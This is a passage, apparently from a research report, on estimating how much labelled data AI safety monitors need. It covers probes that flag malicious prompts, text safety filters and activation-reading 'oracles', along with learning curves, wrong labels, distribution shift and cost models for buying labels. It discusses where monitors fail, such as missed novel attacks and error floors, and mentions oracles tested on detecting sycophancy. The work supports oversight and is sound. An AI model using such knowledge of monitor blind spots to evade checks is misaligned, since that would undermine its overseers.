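False-positive rates shift too. Another of their designs, which adds up the highest token scores in the prompt, flagged 0.3% of short harmless prompts and 7.76% of long ones, probably because a long prompt contains more tokens that might score highly by chance. But a threshold can transfer well. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated three earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and those systems refused 0.036% to 0.073% of production traffic.

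A team can estimate the effect of a shift before deployment by leaving whole data sources out of training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes to detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. On held-out prompts from the same sources, a probe on an eight-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.997. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn, the AUROC was 0.912, so the probe's error (1 − AUROC) was nearly 30 times as large (0.088 instead of 0.003). Across four language models, leaving out a dataset lowered AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points compared with ordinary cross-validation.

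One reason is that a probe can learn to recognise a dataset instead of an attack. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so a probe could infer the label from the source. But the accuracy gap was still 12.5 points on datasets that contained both. Reweighting the examples, balancing the classes and removing the directions that identify a dataset did not close the gap.

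Fomin's lower figure may somewhat underestimate performance in deployment. It pools scores from many separately trained probes, whose scales may differ, and real traffic may resemble the training data more closely than a held-out dataset does. Still, a learning curve measured on sources excluded from training is a better guide to the lowest performance to expect than one measured on the same sources used for training.

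A few real examples can improve a probe trained on a much larger synthetic set. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic messages written by GPT-4o, then continued training on labelled real examples from the same sources as the test sets. As few as 32 of these improved performance significantly, and with more, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. Even with 256 real examples, a probe also trained on the synthetic data did better than one trained on the real examples alone.

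Changing how a probe reads the activations has been less successful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They hoped these features, which are often easier to interpret, would help probes cope with poor data. On 113 classification datasets, they varied the training set size from 2 to 1,024 examples, the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and the share of flipped labels from 0% to 50%. They also tested probes on eight datasets with distribution shifts.

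The new features gave no average advantage under any of these conditions, and under a shift they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. For example, one feature identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 when the sentences were in French. The tests with few positives are also mild compared with deployment, since a 5% positive rate is 5,000 times the rate of one attack in 100,000.

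### Paraphrases and templates

A dataset of 10,000 examples may contain much less information than its size suggests. Suppose it consists of 500 scenarios with 20 paraphrases each. Survey statisticians calculate an effective sample size for grouped data like this:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of examples per group and ρ is the correlation between results for two examples in the same group. The 10,000 examples are equivalent to about 950 independent ones if ρ is 0.5, and to 500 if ρ is 1.

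The formula applies directly to test sets. If those 10,000 examples were harmless and used as a test set, a single scenario could produce all 10 expected false alarms, so the range of 5 to 18 would be much too narrow. For training sets, the formula is only a rough guide, because paraphrases can still train a probe to ignore differences in wording.

Paraphrases also distort the shape of a learning curve. A random subset of 100 examples from this dataset covers about 91 scenarios, and a subset of 1,000 covers about 439. The early anchors therefore mostly measure the benefit of new scenarios, while examples beyond 1,000 mostly add new wording. A team that extends the early slope and then adds more paraphrases will get less improvement than it forecast. It should draw whole scenarios at each anchor and count its data requirement in scenarios.

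All paraphrases of a scenario must also go in the same set, either training or test. With 20 paraphrases per scenario and a random split, almost every test example would have a near-copy in the training set. Kramár and colleagues found this problem in their long attacks, which they made by placing short requests in long documents. Of 2,147 long attacks, 1,711 shared their core request with a training example. Removing those left 436, about a fifth of the original number.

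New kinds of example can matter more than new scenarios of a familiar kind, as the long prompts showed. Checkervarty's rule can roughly rank concepts by how much variety they need. The sources in the training set should also overlap in style and vocabulary, to avoid the giveaway words that Wu and Wei found in public safety datasets.

### Learning curves of text safety filters

Recent results from text filters suggest that performance flattens early. Na trained a classifier with 395 million parameters on a public set of 127,465 labelled conversations. Its average F1 was 81.43 with a quarter of the data and 82.90 (standard deviation 0.26 across three runs) with all of it.

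Quadrupling the data removed only 8% of the shortfall from 100. If the shortfall followed a pure power law, the exponent would be about 0.06, and halving the shortfall would take more than 100,000 times as much data. A floor on the shortfall is a more natural explanation, although two data points can't distinguish it from a pure power law. Training longer on the same data also raised the score to 83.37, a gain about a third as large as the one from quadrupling the data.

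The classifier catches 44.8% of harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate. This curve plots F1, so it doesn't show whether more data would raise that percentage.

Cunningham and colleagues report a similar result for a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. They trained it on about 25% of their synthetic conversations because using more did not improve it. They don't give the size of the dataset or a full curve, so other teams can't use the result to estimate how many labels they need. It's also unclear whether the probe stopped improving because of the limits of a linear probe, the difference between the synthetic conversations and the red-teamers' attacks, or something else.

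Changes to the probe did help. Reading every layer worked better than reading fewer. Averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens and concentrating training on the most suspicious ones also reduced the number of missed attacks.

A comparison of published filters is weaker evidence than a learning curve. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for filters that check the reasoning and answers of language models, compared two filters built on the same base model. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which had more training data, consistently had a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard-8B. But the filters may also differ in data quality, labelling and training settings, so *TRACE* treats the result as only suggestive.

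### Wrong labels

Random mistakes in the training labels mainly slow a learning curve down. Suppose harmful examples are labeled +1, harmless ones are labeled −1, and each label has a probability η of being flipped. On average, the flips multiply each label's signal by 1 − 2η, while the noise stays about the same. Because the standard error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, the team needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels to compensate. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are wrong, 2.8 times at 20% and 6.25 times at 30%.

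Na tested random flips directly. The table compares the measured F1 with a prediction that combines this rule with the exponent of 0.06 from above.

| Training labels flipped | Predicted F1 | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 83.04 |
| 10% | 82.6 | 82.16 |
| 20% | 82.0 | 81.54 |
| 30% | 81.1 | 80.56 |

The rule is slightly optimistic but close. Losing most of the effective data reduced performance only a little because the curve was already nearly flat. On a steep part of the curve, the same labeling mistakes would reduce it far more. The loss also depends on the type of model. A smaller one lost 1.55 points for every 10% of labels flipped, almost twice the main classifier's 0.81.

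Systematic labelling mistakes are worse than random ones, because the monitor learns them more thoroughly as data is added. If a labeller always marks one kind of attack as harmless, the monitor's true error floor rises, and the measured error may not show this if the same labeller also marked the test set. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label both their training and test data, and acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. They checked samples by hand and found high agreement, but they had also removed cases that GPT-4o had labelled ambiguous, and real traffic will contain such cases.

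Mistakes in the test labels raise the measured floor and make improvement harder to see. If the true error is e and a share η of test labels is wrong at random, the measured error is η + e(1 − 2η). With 3% of labels wrong, halving the true error from 2% to 1% lowers the measured error only from 4.9% to 3.9%, so the curve seems to level off while the monitor is still improving quickly.

These mistakes can be common in well-known datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard test of grammar. The majority vote differed from 25% of the original labels. In an earlier check, native English speakers had disagreed with 13% of labels.

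When a monitor's false-positive rate is low, a few wrong labels can greatly inflate the measured rate. Suppose 1% of a test set labeled harmless is actually harmful, and the monitor catches 80% of harmful cases with a true false-positive rate of 0.1%. The measured rate would be about 0.9%, nine times too high. The team can correct this by checking only the conversations the monitor flagged, about 90 in a set of 10,000.

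### When attacks, rules and models change

A learning curve describes a fixed task, but a monitor's task changes after deployment. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of the attacks its training data covers and 60% of new kinds. If another 1% of all attacks moves to new kinds each month, the miss rate rises from 5% to 11.6% after a year. To hold the miss rate steady, the team needs new examples every month in addition to the initial training set, which is one reason to collect data in rounds.

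The definition of harm can change too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a way to make such changes easier. Developers write categories of permitted and forbidden content and use them to generate labelled training data. When a new threat appears, they can update the categories and generate new data. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones because they limit false alarms. Synthetic data has weaknesses, so the team still needs to test the new monitor on real traffic.

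Retraining a monitor may take less data than the original training. Na argues that a classifier that learns most of what it can from a quarter of its data takes few resources to retrain when policies change. But the experiment varied the amount of data under a fixed policy, so the learning curve may differ for a new one.

A probe also depends on the model it reads. Cunningham and colleagues ran their experiments on activations from Claude Sonnet 4, but their production probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5. After such a change, a team can reuse its labelled conversations but should remeasure at least a few anchors, because the new model may have a different floor.

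Teams can detect changes in false alarms much sooner than changes in misses. If a monitor flags 0.05% of a million conversations a day, it produces about 500 flags, and that number varies by about 22 by chance. A rise to 600 would be noticeable within a day. A new kind of attack that the monitor misses produces no flags, so the team will find it only by labelling unflagged traffic or commissioning new tests.

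## How much data does a translator of activations need?

Nobody can yet say with confidence how much data a translator needs. Developers trained recent translators on about a million examples, but they didn't derive that number from a learning curve. No published study appears to have forecast how much data a translator would need to reach a target and then checked the forecast. A few studies have compared translators trained on different amounts or kinds of data, and their results suggest that data needs would be harder to forecast for a translator than for a probe.

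### How a translator learns to read activations

In the method of Karvonen and colleagues, a subject model reads a text, such as a film review, and a program saves its activations at one or more words. The translator starts as a copy of the subject model. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a placeholder for each activation, and a question, such as whether the review is positive. After the translator's second layer, the program adds the saved activation v to the translator's own activation h at each placeholder:

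h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

The bars stand for length, so the added activation always has the same length as h, whichever layer it came from. The translator never receives the review itself. Training adjusts a small set of extra weights to make the right answer more likely.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a translator that can read another model's activations. An adapter network turns each activation into a series of word-like vectors for the translator. In the first stage of training, the adapter learns from 469,000 samples to rebuild the text up to the activation's position. In the second, the adapter and the translator train together on about 950,000 question-and-answer pairs. Skipping the first stage lowered every score, and the drop was larger with the full set of pairs than with about half of it.

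### Free examples and examples that need an answer key

The million examples that Karvonen and colleagues used came from three sources:

| Training task | Examples | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the words before or after an activation | 600,000 | The text itself |
| Answer a yes-or-no question about a text | 336,000 | Seven datasets that other researchers had labelled |
| Answer a question about a chatbot's hidden instructions | 64,000 | The instructions, which the researchers know |

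The first kind is nearly free. The second kind was cheap only because the labels already existed, and a team that wants its translator to recognise a new concept, such as sabotage, may have to pay for new labels. The third kind comes from LatentQA (Pan et al., 2024), which introduced question-and-answer training for activations.

A correct answer can still make a poor training example. *Building Better Activation Oracles* argues that many LatentQA answers are hard to recover from the activations, so training on them may teach a translator to guess. The researchers built a replacement dataset from the subject model's own written reasoning. A language model splits the reasoning in two and writes a question that the second part answers. The translator has to answer it from activations in the first part.

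*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also takes its answers from the subject model's behaviour. For one of its datasets, the researchers sampled five responses to each prompt and had another language model write questions whose answers fitted at least four of them. This uses computing time instead of expert time, but it produces errors. In a second dataset, about hidden personality traits, 15.2% of the answers contained a quotation from a different response to the same prompt, and the researchers left those examples in.

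### What happens as the data grow

Karvonen and colleagues trained three translators for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The first learned from 400,000 labelled examples, with no word prediction. The second also had 400,000 examples, but 60% of them were word prediction, so only 160,000 were labelled. It still did better than the first on most measures. The third had the full million examples and did best overall.

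Free examples can therefore replace some labelled ones, so a team would have to say how many examples of each kind its translator needs. A shortage of one kind may not matter if the team has plenty of another.

These are the main experiments that varied the amount or source of the data:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | 400,000 and 1 million examples of the same mixture | The larger set did better |
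| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | 200,000, 422,000, 750,000 and 951,000 question-and-answer pairs | More pairs, which were also more varied, did better |
| *Building Better Activation Oracles* | Different data sources, always 50 million tokens | The benchmark score rose from 0.244 to as much as 0.310 from changing one source |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Up to 3.46 million tokens of answers | Average AUROC rose smoothly to about 0.907 |

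Karvonen and colleagues conclude that developers can improve these translators simply by adding more data and more varied data, but their two dataset sizes are too few to fit a curve. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tests four sizes, the largest less than five times the smallest. The variety of the questions also grew with their number, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of quantity.

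The results also depend on the subject model. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, gave each model only a person's name, and asked the translator for details such as the person's favourite food. For the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was about 35% and the differences between training mixtures were within the margin of error, so a test on that model alone would have shown no clear benefit from more varied data.

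The source of the data can matter as much as the amount. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, replacing LatentQA with the new questions raised the benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310, with the number of training tokens unchanged. Replacing the web text used for word prediction with text the subject model had written raised it to 0.274. If a team improves its data source, its earlier learning curve will probably be out of date.

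The most detailed learning curve comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, which studies a system that is not quite a translator. The paper trains an "observer", a new role within the subject model, to answer questions about what the model did or will do. The observer reads the whole conversation and shares the model's weights, so it doesn't need activations to be inserted. The observer's average AUROC on five held-out tests at first rose by about the same amount each time the number of training tokens doubled.

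The curve plots performance against tokens seen during training, so strictly it is a training curve. It is a better substitute for a learning curve than most training curves, because the model saw each example only once and the learning rate stayed constant. The researchers didn't use the early part of the curve to predict the rest.

On the same tests, an activation oracle (Karvonen and colleagues' kind of translator) had an average AUROC of 0.796. The oracle came from another project and had learned different tasks, so this doesn't show that it needed more data. When both systems had to predict features of a response before the model had written it, the oracle was right 71% of the time and the observer 63%. Results also depend on which model is trained, since two larger models from other families trained on the observer's data reached AUROCs of only 0.684 and 0.647.

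The compute required probably doesn't explain why nobody has published a checked forecast. Training on the million examples for Qwen3-8B took only 10 GPU-hours, so training four more oracles on 62,500, 125,000, 250,000 and 500,000 examples would take a little over nine GPU-hours if time is proportional to data. A team could fit a formula to those four results and compare its forecast for a million examples with the actual result.

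Retuning the learning rate for each dataset would multiply the number of training runs. Karvonen and colleagues tried six learning rates for an oracle trained only on questions about hidden instructions. On one test, the best rate gave 91% accuracy and the second best 65%. When they trained on the full mixture, five of the six rates gave similar results, so skipping the retuning would distort the curve most where the datasets are small and narrow.

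### One translator, many scores

Researchers have not agreed on how to score a translator's open-ended answers, whereas a team forecasting a probe's data needs can choose one measure, such as AUROC or the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-positive rate. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* measures how closely an answer matches a reference in its words, characters and meaning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* combines 11 tests, some of which use another language model as a judge. It warns that these judges are noisy and that several scores change with the wording of the question.

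Even on a single task, the choice of measure can decide whether a translator seems to work. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, published in March 2026, reported results near chance on tasks such as detecting sycophancy. *Building Better Activation Oracles* traces much of this to a tendency to answer "no". On one sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing, but an AUROC of 0.83 when the researchers ranked cases by how likely the oracle was to say "yes". The oracle needed a different threshold, but a forecast based on accuracy might have suggested that it needed far more training data.

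How a team uses the translator also affects its score. The same oracle's explanations of why a model was about to change its mind scored an average of 1.26 out of 5 when it was given one activation, and 2.10 when it was given the last 50. On a test of finding a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. Neither change required new training data, so a team should settle both choices before measuring a learning curve.

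Some scores can get worse as a translator becomes more useful. An answer such as "the model is thinking about a problem" is almost never false, but the reader learns nothing from it. Training on the new questions in *Building Better Activation Oracles* made the oracle's claims more specific. This gave the judge more to mark as false, so at first the oracle seemed to hallucinate more. On a learning curve, a change like this could look like a dip.

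A team with a single yes-or-no question may not need a translator. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles trained on narrow tasks consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. The team can train a probe instead, and data forecasts for probes are at least somewhat better tested.

### Mixed tasks and an unknown floor

An average score over several tasks can hide the one that is short of data. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tested this with about 500,000 question-and-answer pairs. One translator trained only on classification and summary questions. A second trained on the same questions and then on questions about facts, and a third trained on all three kinds together. The table shows how similar in meaning their answers were to the reference answers, with higher scores being better.

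| Training | Classification and summaries | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| No questions about facts | 0.314 | 0.143 |
| Questions about facts added afterwards | 0.195 | 0.366 |
| All three kinds together | 0.314 | 0.361 |

A learning curve for the first translator would not have predicted the jump from 0.143 to 0.361, because the improvement came from a new kind of question. Order matters too, as the second row shows. The second translator saw every kind of question but lost much of what it had learned first. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports the same kind of forgetting and recommends that at least 10% of the data at every stage come from other tasks. A team would have to keep the proportions of tasks fixed at every anchor, shuffle the tasks together, and plot each task separately to get a usable learning curve.

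It's also hard to know how good a translator could become. When a probe's error reaches its floor, the team knows which cases it got wrong. But if a translator fails to name an invented person's favourite food, the fact may be present in the activations in a form the translator hasn't learned to read, or it may be missing, in which case more training data won't help. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about invented people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. The researchers suspect that the activations don't hold the facts in a robust form. On a related dataset, linear probes reached only 25% accuracy.

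### Why a falling loss can mislead

A translator can often answer a question about a text without extracting anything about how the subject model processed it. If it can reconstruct the words of a film review from the activations, it can classify the review from those words alone. Researchers call this text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues used a single activation in two-thirds of their yes-or-no examples, partly because a full sequence of activations often contains enough information to reconstruct the text.

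Suppose 70% of a team's test questions can be answered from the nearby text, and the other 30% require information that isn't in the text. As the training set grows from 100,000 examples to a million, the translator gets better at the first kind, but its accuracy on the second stays at 10%.

| Training examples | Right, from the text | Right, not in the text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70% | 10% | 52% |
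| 1 million | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Best possible if the second kind never improves | 100% | 10% | 73% |

A team that saw only the last column might extrapolate the gain of 14 points per tenfold increase in data and plan to reach 80% with 10 million examples. It would never reach 80%, and the remaining errors would be on the questions the team built the translator to answer.

Training loss, which measures how well the translator predicts the words of the right answers, has the same weakness. It is tempting to forecast because it varies so little between runs. Five training runs of *Universal Activation Verbalizer* with the same amount of data had a validation loss of 1.8428 with a standard deviation of 0.0012. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that word-prediction loss follows a very strong scaling law, but warns that the translator may just be fitting surface statistics, with no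 meaningful gain on the tests. Most of the gain on those tests came in the first tenth of training.

A lower loss doesn't always bring better answers, even on the same questions. When *Universal Activation Verbalizer* replaced a translator of four billion parameters with one of eight billion, the validation loss fell from 1.64 to 1.56. The answers shared slightly more wording with the references, but their similarity in meaning to the references barely changed (0.369 and 0.368).

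A control with no access to the activations can show how much of a translator's score doesn't depend on them. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* kept a translator's trained weights but removed the activations. This control had learned the format of the questions and the likely answers, and it kept much of the gain on classification but did much worse on facts and summaries. A team could plot the scores of its translator and such a control at every anchor. If both scores rise and the gap between them doesn't grow, more data is only improving guesses that can be made without the activations.

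This control doesn't catch text inversion, because it has no access to the text either. Catching it requires comparing the oracle with a model that sees the text but not the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that such a model performed about as well as the oracle in a comparison early in the project, but doesn't consider the result reliable enough to be strong evidence. The paper's benchmark includes a cleaner test, which takes activations from identical words in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ.

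Forecasting is easier for tools with a single numerical score. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders, for example, by how much of the variation in the original activations they can rebuild from their features. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) fits this score, the explained variance, with a formula:

EV = E∞ − A D^(−α) − B N^(−β)

Here D is the number of features and N is the effective number of activations in the training data, with repeats counting for less. The other letters are constants. The fitted ceiling E∞ was 0.760, and the best measured score was 0.7197. The formula separates the shortfall caused by too few features from that caused by too little data, so a developer can see which to fix.

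The round-trip translators of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can also be scored, by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. A team could probably forecast this score in the same way, without an answer key. But the forecast would only be about the match, and a text can help rebuild an activation without being a true description of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do report that, by their own tests, the explanations become more informative over training, even though training rewards only the match. If that relationship held across dataset sizes, a forecast of the match would be much more useful.

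### Lessons from translating human languages

Machine translation between human languages is the closest field with a long record of forecasting data needs from learning curves. Schram and colleagues cite *Prediction of Learning Curves in Machine Translation* (Prasanth Kolachina and colleagues, 2012) among the early studies that fitted formulas to measured scores and extended them to larger training sets.

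Schram and colleagues' own method, which uses the curves of related language pairs, had a lower average error than a simple average of the curves with the same source or target language. They also gave it the full curves for translation models with 175 million and 615 million parameters, but only the first part of the curve for a model with 1.2 billion. The method predicted the last nine points of the largest model's curve more accurately than a set of fitted formulas did, although its predictions were more uncertain, especially for translation into Tagalog.

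The same approach might work for activations, with subject models in place of languages. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* used one translator model and one set of questions for four subject models from three families. Its final scores for similarity in meaning were all between 0.354 and 0.377, which gives some reason to hope that the learning curves are similar too. A team could then measure full curves on small subject models, measure only the start of the curve on a large one, and predict the rest. As with language pairs, the team would still have to convert a predicted score into an amount of data, and Schram and colleagues tested only the predicted scores.

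The comparison with language translation fails because activations have no reference descriptions to check answers against. A bilingual person can read a French sentence and write a good English version, which a system couldn't guess without reading the sentence. Nobody can read an activation and write the correct description, so researchers compare a translator's answers with the text that the subject model read or with what it did next. A match shows that the answer is right about the text or the behaviour, but the translator may have worked it out without learning what the subject model was representing.

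## How should a team plan data collection around an uncertain forecast?

If a team buys exactly the median amount of data that a well-calibrated forecast says it will need, it will miss its target half the time. It does better to treat the data requirement as a probability distribution and weigh the price of extra labels against the consequences of falling short.

*Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) treats planning data collection as a cost problem. A team starts with q₀ labelled examples, pays c for each new one, and has T rounds of collection to reach its target. After each round, it retrains the model and stops if the model meets the target. If the model still falls short after the last round, the team pays a penalty P. In the paper's example, a startup has five years to build an object detector, pays $1 per image, and loses $1 million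 in profit if it fails. For a monitor, P might be the cost of a delayed release or of paying people to review conversations by hand.

### A single purchase

Let F(q) be the probability that q examples are enough, and f(q) the density of that distribution. With one round, the expected cost of growing the dataset to q examples is

c(q − q₀) + P(1 − F(q))

One more example costs c. The probability that it turns a miss into a success is about f(q), so it saves P f(q) on average. The team should therefore keep buying until

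c = P f(q)

This equation often has two solutions. The team wants the larger one, where the density is falling, and should check that it costs less than buying nothing.

Suppose a team has 2,000 labels and forecasts that it will need a median of 20,000. Its forecast is log-normal with a log standard deviation of ln 2, which gives a 68% chance that the requirement is between 10,000 and 40,000. Each label costs $1, and missing the target costs $200,000. The expected total cost is lowest when one more label would reduce the expected loss by exactly $1, which happens where the forecast's density f(q) equals 1/200,000. This density is f(q) = φ(x)/(q ln 2), where x = log₂(q/20,000) and φ is the standard normal density. Solving gives x = 1.30, so the team should plan for about 49,000 labels in total.

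| Total labels | Chance of reaching the target | Cost of new labels | Expected penalty | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50% | $18,000 | $100,000 | $118,000 |
| 40,000 | 84% | $38,000 | $31,700 | $69,700 |
| 49,000 | 90% | $47,000 | $19,600 | $66,600 |
| 80,000 | 98% | $78,000 | $4,600 | $82,600 |

The best number of labels to buy is almost two and a half times the median forecast. The cost changes little near that number, so a team that buys anywhere from 40,000 to 60,000 labels loses little.

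Some teams will find it easier to name an acceptable risk than a penalty for missing the target. Mahmood and colleagues prove that either is enough, because the best single purchase, if buying is worthwhile at all, is always a quantile of the requirement. A team that wants a 95% chance of success here should have about 62,500 labels, which is the best amount if a miss costs about $420,000. A 99% chance takes about 100,000 labels, which is the best amount if a miss costs $2.6 million. If a miss costs less than about $36,000, the team should buy nothing and accept the miss.

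The number of labels to collect depends heavily on the width of the forecast distribution. If the team believes its forecast is twice as precise as it really is (a log standard deviation of half of ln 2 instead of ln 2), it will stop at about 38,500 labels, expecting a 97% chance of success when the actual chance is 83%.

### When the target may be below the floor

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that no amount of this data will reach the target, and that otherwise the amount needed follows the same log-normal distribution. An extra label is useful only 80% as often, so the rule becomes c = 0.8 P f(q), and the best total falls from 49,000 to about 45,500 labels.

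The purchase hardly changes, but the chance of success drops from 90% to 71% and the expected cost rises from $66,600 to about $102,400. No amount of spending can bring the chance of success back to 90%. If the team buys 45,500 labels and misses the target, there is a 68% chance that the target was never reachable.

It is therefore worth paying to find out about the floor first. A conclusive test would save the team about $9,000 on average, mostly by keeping it from buying labels when no number of them would be enough. The savings would be larger if the team had a good alternative to switch to.

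Mahmood and colleagues assume that some amount of data always reaches the target. A team using their method has to add its own estimate of the chance that no amount will be enough, for example the share of bootstrap fits whose floor is above the target.

### Several rounds

With two rounds, the team pays for the second batch only if the first one falls short. The expected cost is

c(q₁ − q₀) + c(q₂ − q₁)(1 − F(q₁)) + P(1 − F(q₂))

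where q₁ and q₂ are the total numbers of labels after each round. In the original example, without the 20% risk, the best plan is to go to about 29,500 labels and, if that isn't enough, to about 72,000. The expected cost falls from $66,600 to $46,200, and the chance of success rises from 90% to 97%. The team can afford a larger maximum because it will need the second batch only 29% of the time.

This calculation leaves out the cost of delay. If the time lost to a second round costs d, the expected cost rises by d(1 − F(q₁)). With these purchase sizes, two rounds remain cheaper than one unless the delay costs more than about $71,000.

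The first round also provides evidence about the floor. With the 20% risk included, the best plan is to buy about 26,000 labels and then 58,000, at an expected cost of $89,400. If the first 26,000 fall short, that alone raises the chance that the target is unreachable from 20% to 42%. The new score, used as an anchor, will usually move that number further, and the team can still cancel the second purchase.

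Jain and colleagues limited how much data they collected in each round, which prevented most of the large overshoots described earlier. With this limit, they needed about 3.4 rounds on average for both their classification and their detection datasets. They used the same limit for every dataset, so a team could try it without tuning. A team with time for only one round loses this protection.

### How well the cost model works in practice

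Mahmood and colleagues' algorithm, Learn-Optimize-Collect, bootstraps a power-law fit to the partial learning curve and smooths the resulting estimates of the data requirement into a distribution. It then finds the cheapest plan for all remaining rounds, but the team makes only the next purchase before retraining the model and refitting the curve.

They tested it on six image tasks, using the same kind of simulated data purchases as Lucas and colleagues. The baseline bought the amount of data that a single fitted power law predicted it would need. The table shows the share of targets each method missed and, when the new algorithm succeeded, how much more than the minimum it spent.

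| Task | One round: power law missed | New algorithm missed | Extra spending | Five rounds: power law missed | New algorithm missed | Extra spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 60% | 19% | 86% | 29% | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56% | 4% | 99% | 48% | 2% | 19% |
| ImageNet | 99% | 37% | 49% | 56% | 2% | 10% |
| BDD100K | 77% | 12% | 203% | 23% | 0% | 35% |
| nuScenes | 95% | 52% | 16% | 62% | 0% | 4% |
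| VOC | 36% | 25% | 56% | 6% | 0% | 84% |

The algorithm usually buys more data than the baseline, so its savings come from avoiding penalties. Over five rounds it rarely missed the target, and on four of the six tasks it spent less than 20% more than the minimum.

With only one round of collection, however, the algorithm missed its target on CIFAR-10 60% of the time, even though the penalty for missing was 10 million times the price of an image. With a penalty that large, an algorithm with a realistic distribution should almost never have missed, so its distribution was far too narrow. Like the bootstrap intervals described earlier, it left out the chance that the formula was wrong. A team should widen such a distribution using the errors of its own past forecasts.

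The cost model also covers data from several sources at different prices. A safety team could use it to divide a budget between expert labels and cheap synthetic ones. Mahmood and colleagues tested a version of this approach on street scenes, where unlabelled images cost between 0.5% and 10% as much as labelled ones. Over five rounds, the algorithm missed 2% to 9% of targets, compared with 16% to 21% for the baseline. With only one round, it spent more than 14 times the minimum at one of these prices. A team that mixes sources therefore has even more reason to buy in stages.

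### When to stop

A team that can keep ordering labels may prefer to skip the long-range forecast and stop when more data no longer helps. Progressive sampling does this by growing the dataset by a constant factor each round. Mohr and van Rijn report a proof that any such schedule is close to optimal in training time for large datasets. The factor also limits how many unnecessary labels the team buys. With doubling, it can end up with almost twice as many labels as it needs. Growing by 40% each round limits the excess to 40% but takes about twice as many rounds.

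The simplest rule is to stop collecting when the latest score is no better than the one before, but a team that follows it will often stop too early. Suppose the true error falls from 10% to 8.1% when the training data doubles, and the team measures each error on a new set of 400 test cases. There is an 18% chance that the second measurement will be no better than the first. Using the same test cases both times reduces this risk, and so does averaging over several training subsets.

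Under a more careful rule, the team trains extra models on training sets close in size to the latest anchor and stops if the local slope is near zero. Mohr and van Rijn point out that this can take more computation than it saves. Training three models, each on 40% of a dataset, takes about 1.2 times as much computation as training one model on all of it. The extra computation matters little for a linear probe, because the labels cost far more than the training.

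None of these rules can distinguish a floor from a temporary plateau, because they use only the end of the curve. The version that Wu and Wei tested was often wrong about whether to switch to a larger model, even though they had tuned its threshold on other tasks. Before a team stops collecting data because the curve has flattened, it should check that the probe's features are on a sensible scale, that the probe's penalty is tuned, and that the curve is flat for every source of test data.

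A team with no hard target can stop when the next batch costs more than the improvement is worth. For the earlier curve with a floor, E = 0.05 + 3n^(−0.5), if each percentage point of error costs the team $2,000 and each label costs $1, the best dataset size is about 4,500 examples. If a point costs $20,000, the best size is about 20,800. One method that Mohr and van Rijn review is to stop the first time the measured net benefit falls, but this rule is again vulnerable to noise and plateaus. Another method calculates the best size from a fitted power law, which suits a team that pays a fixed cost for every batch.

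A stopping point is of little use without a forecast of the score there. Mohr and van Rijn cite a warning from work on software configuration that a team may collect enough data to reach the flat part of the learning curve and only then find that the final score is poor.

### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning, which often picks the examples where the current probe's predictions are least certain, can reduce the number of labels needed, but it changes the learning curve. A learning curve describes random samples from one source, and Mohr and van Rijn exclude active learning from their survey because the chosen examples are not a random sample. Changing the balance between harmful and harmless examples also changes the curve.

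A forecast fitted to random subsets can be too high or too low once an active learning algorithm starts choosing the data. Mahmood and colleagues use the forecast to decide how much data to collect and active learning to decide which data. If active learning works better than random sampling, the team will reach its target with less data than forecast.

To forecast the learning curve for selected examples, the team would have to repeat the selection at each training-set size it measures. The forecast would still be rough, because choosing the best 200 from 2,000 labelled examples is much less selective than choosing 5,000 from a million unlabelled ones. The team should also keep drawing some examples at random and test only on those. Otherwise its test set will fill up with unusually hard cases, and the measured error will no longer match the error on real traffic.

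### When the requirement is unaffordable or infinite

A team in this position has several alternatives to buying more of the same data, and a fairly cheap measurement can support each one.

| Alternative | Measurement | Result that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner labels | Experts relabel the test cases the probe got wrong, and a random sample of the rest | Many of the errors are labelling mistakes |
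| More varied data | The team leaves each data source out of training in turn | Error is much higher on the missing source |
| Another layer or probe design | The team retrains on the same labels with other layers, penalties and designs | Error falls without new labels |
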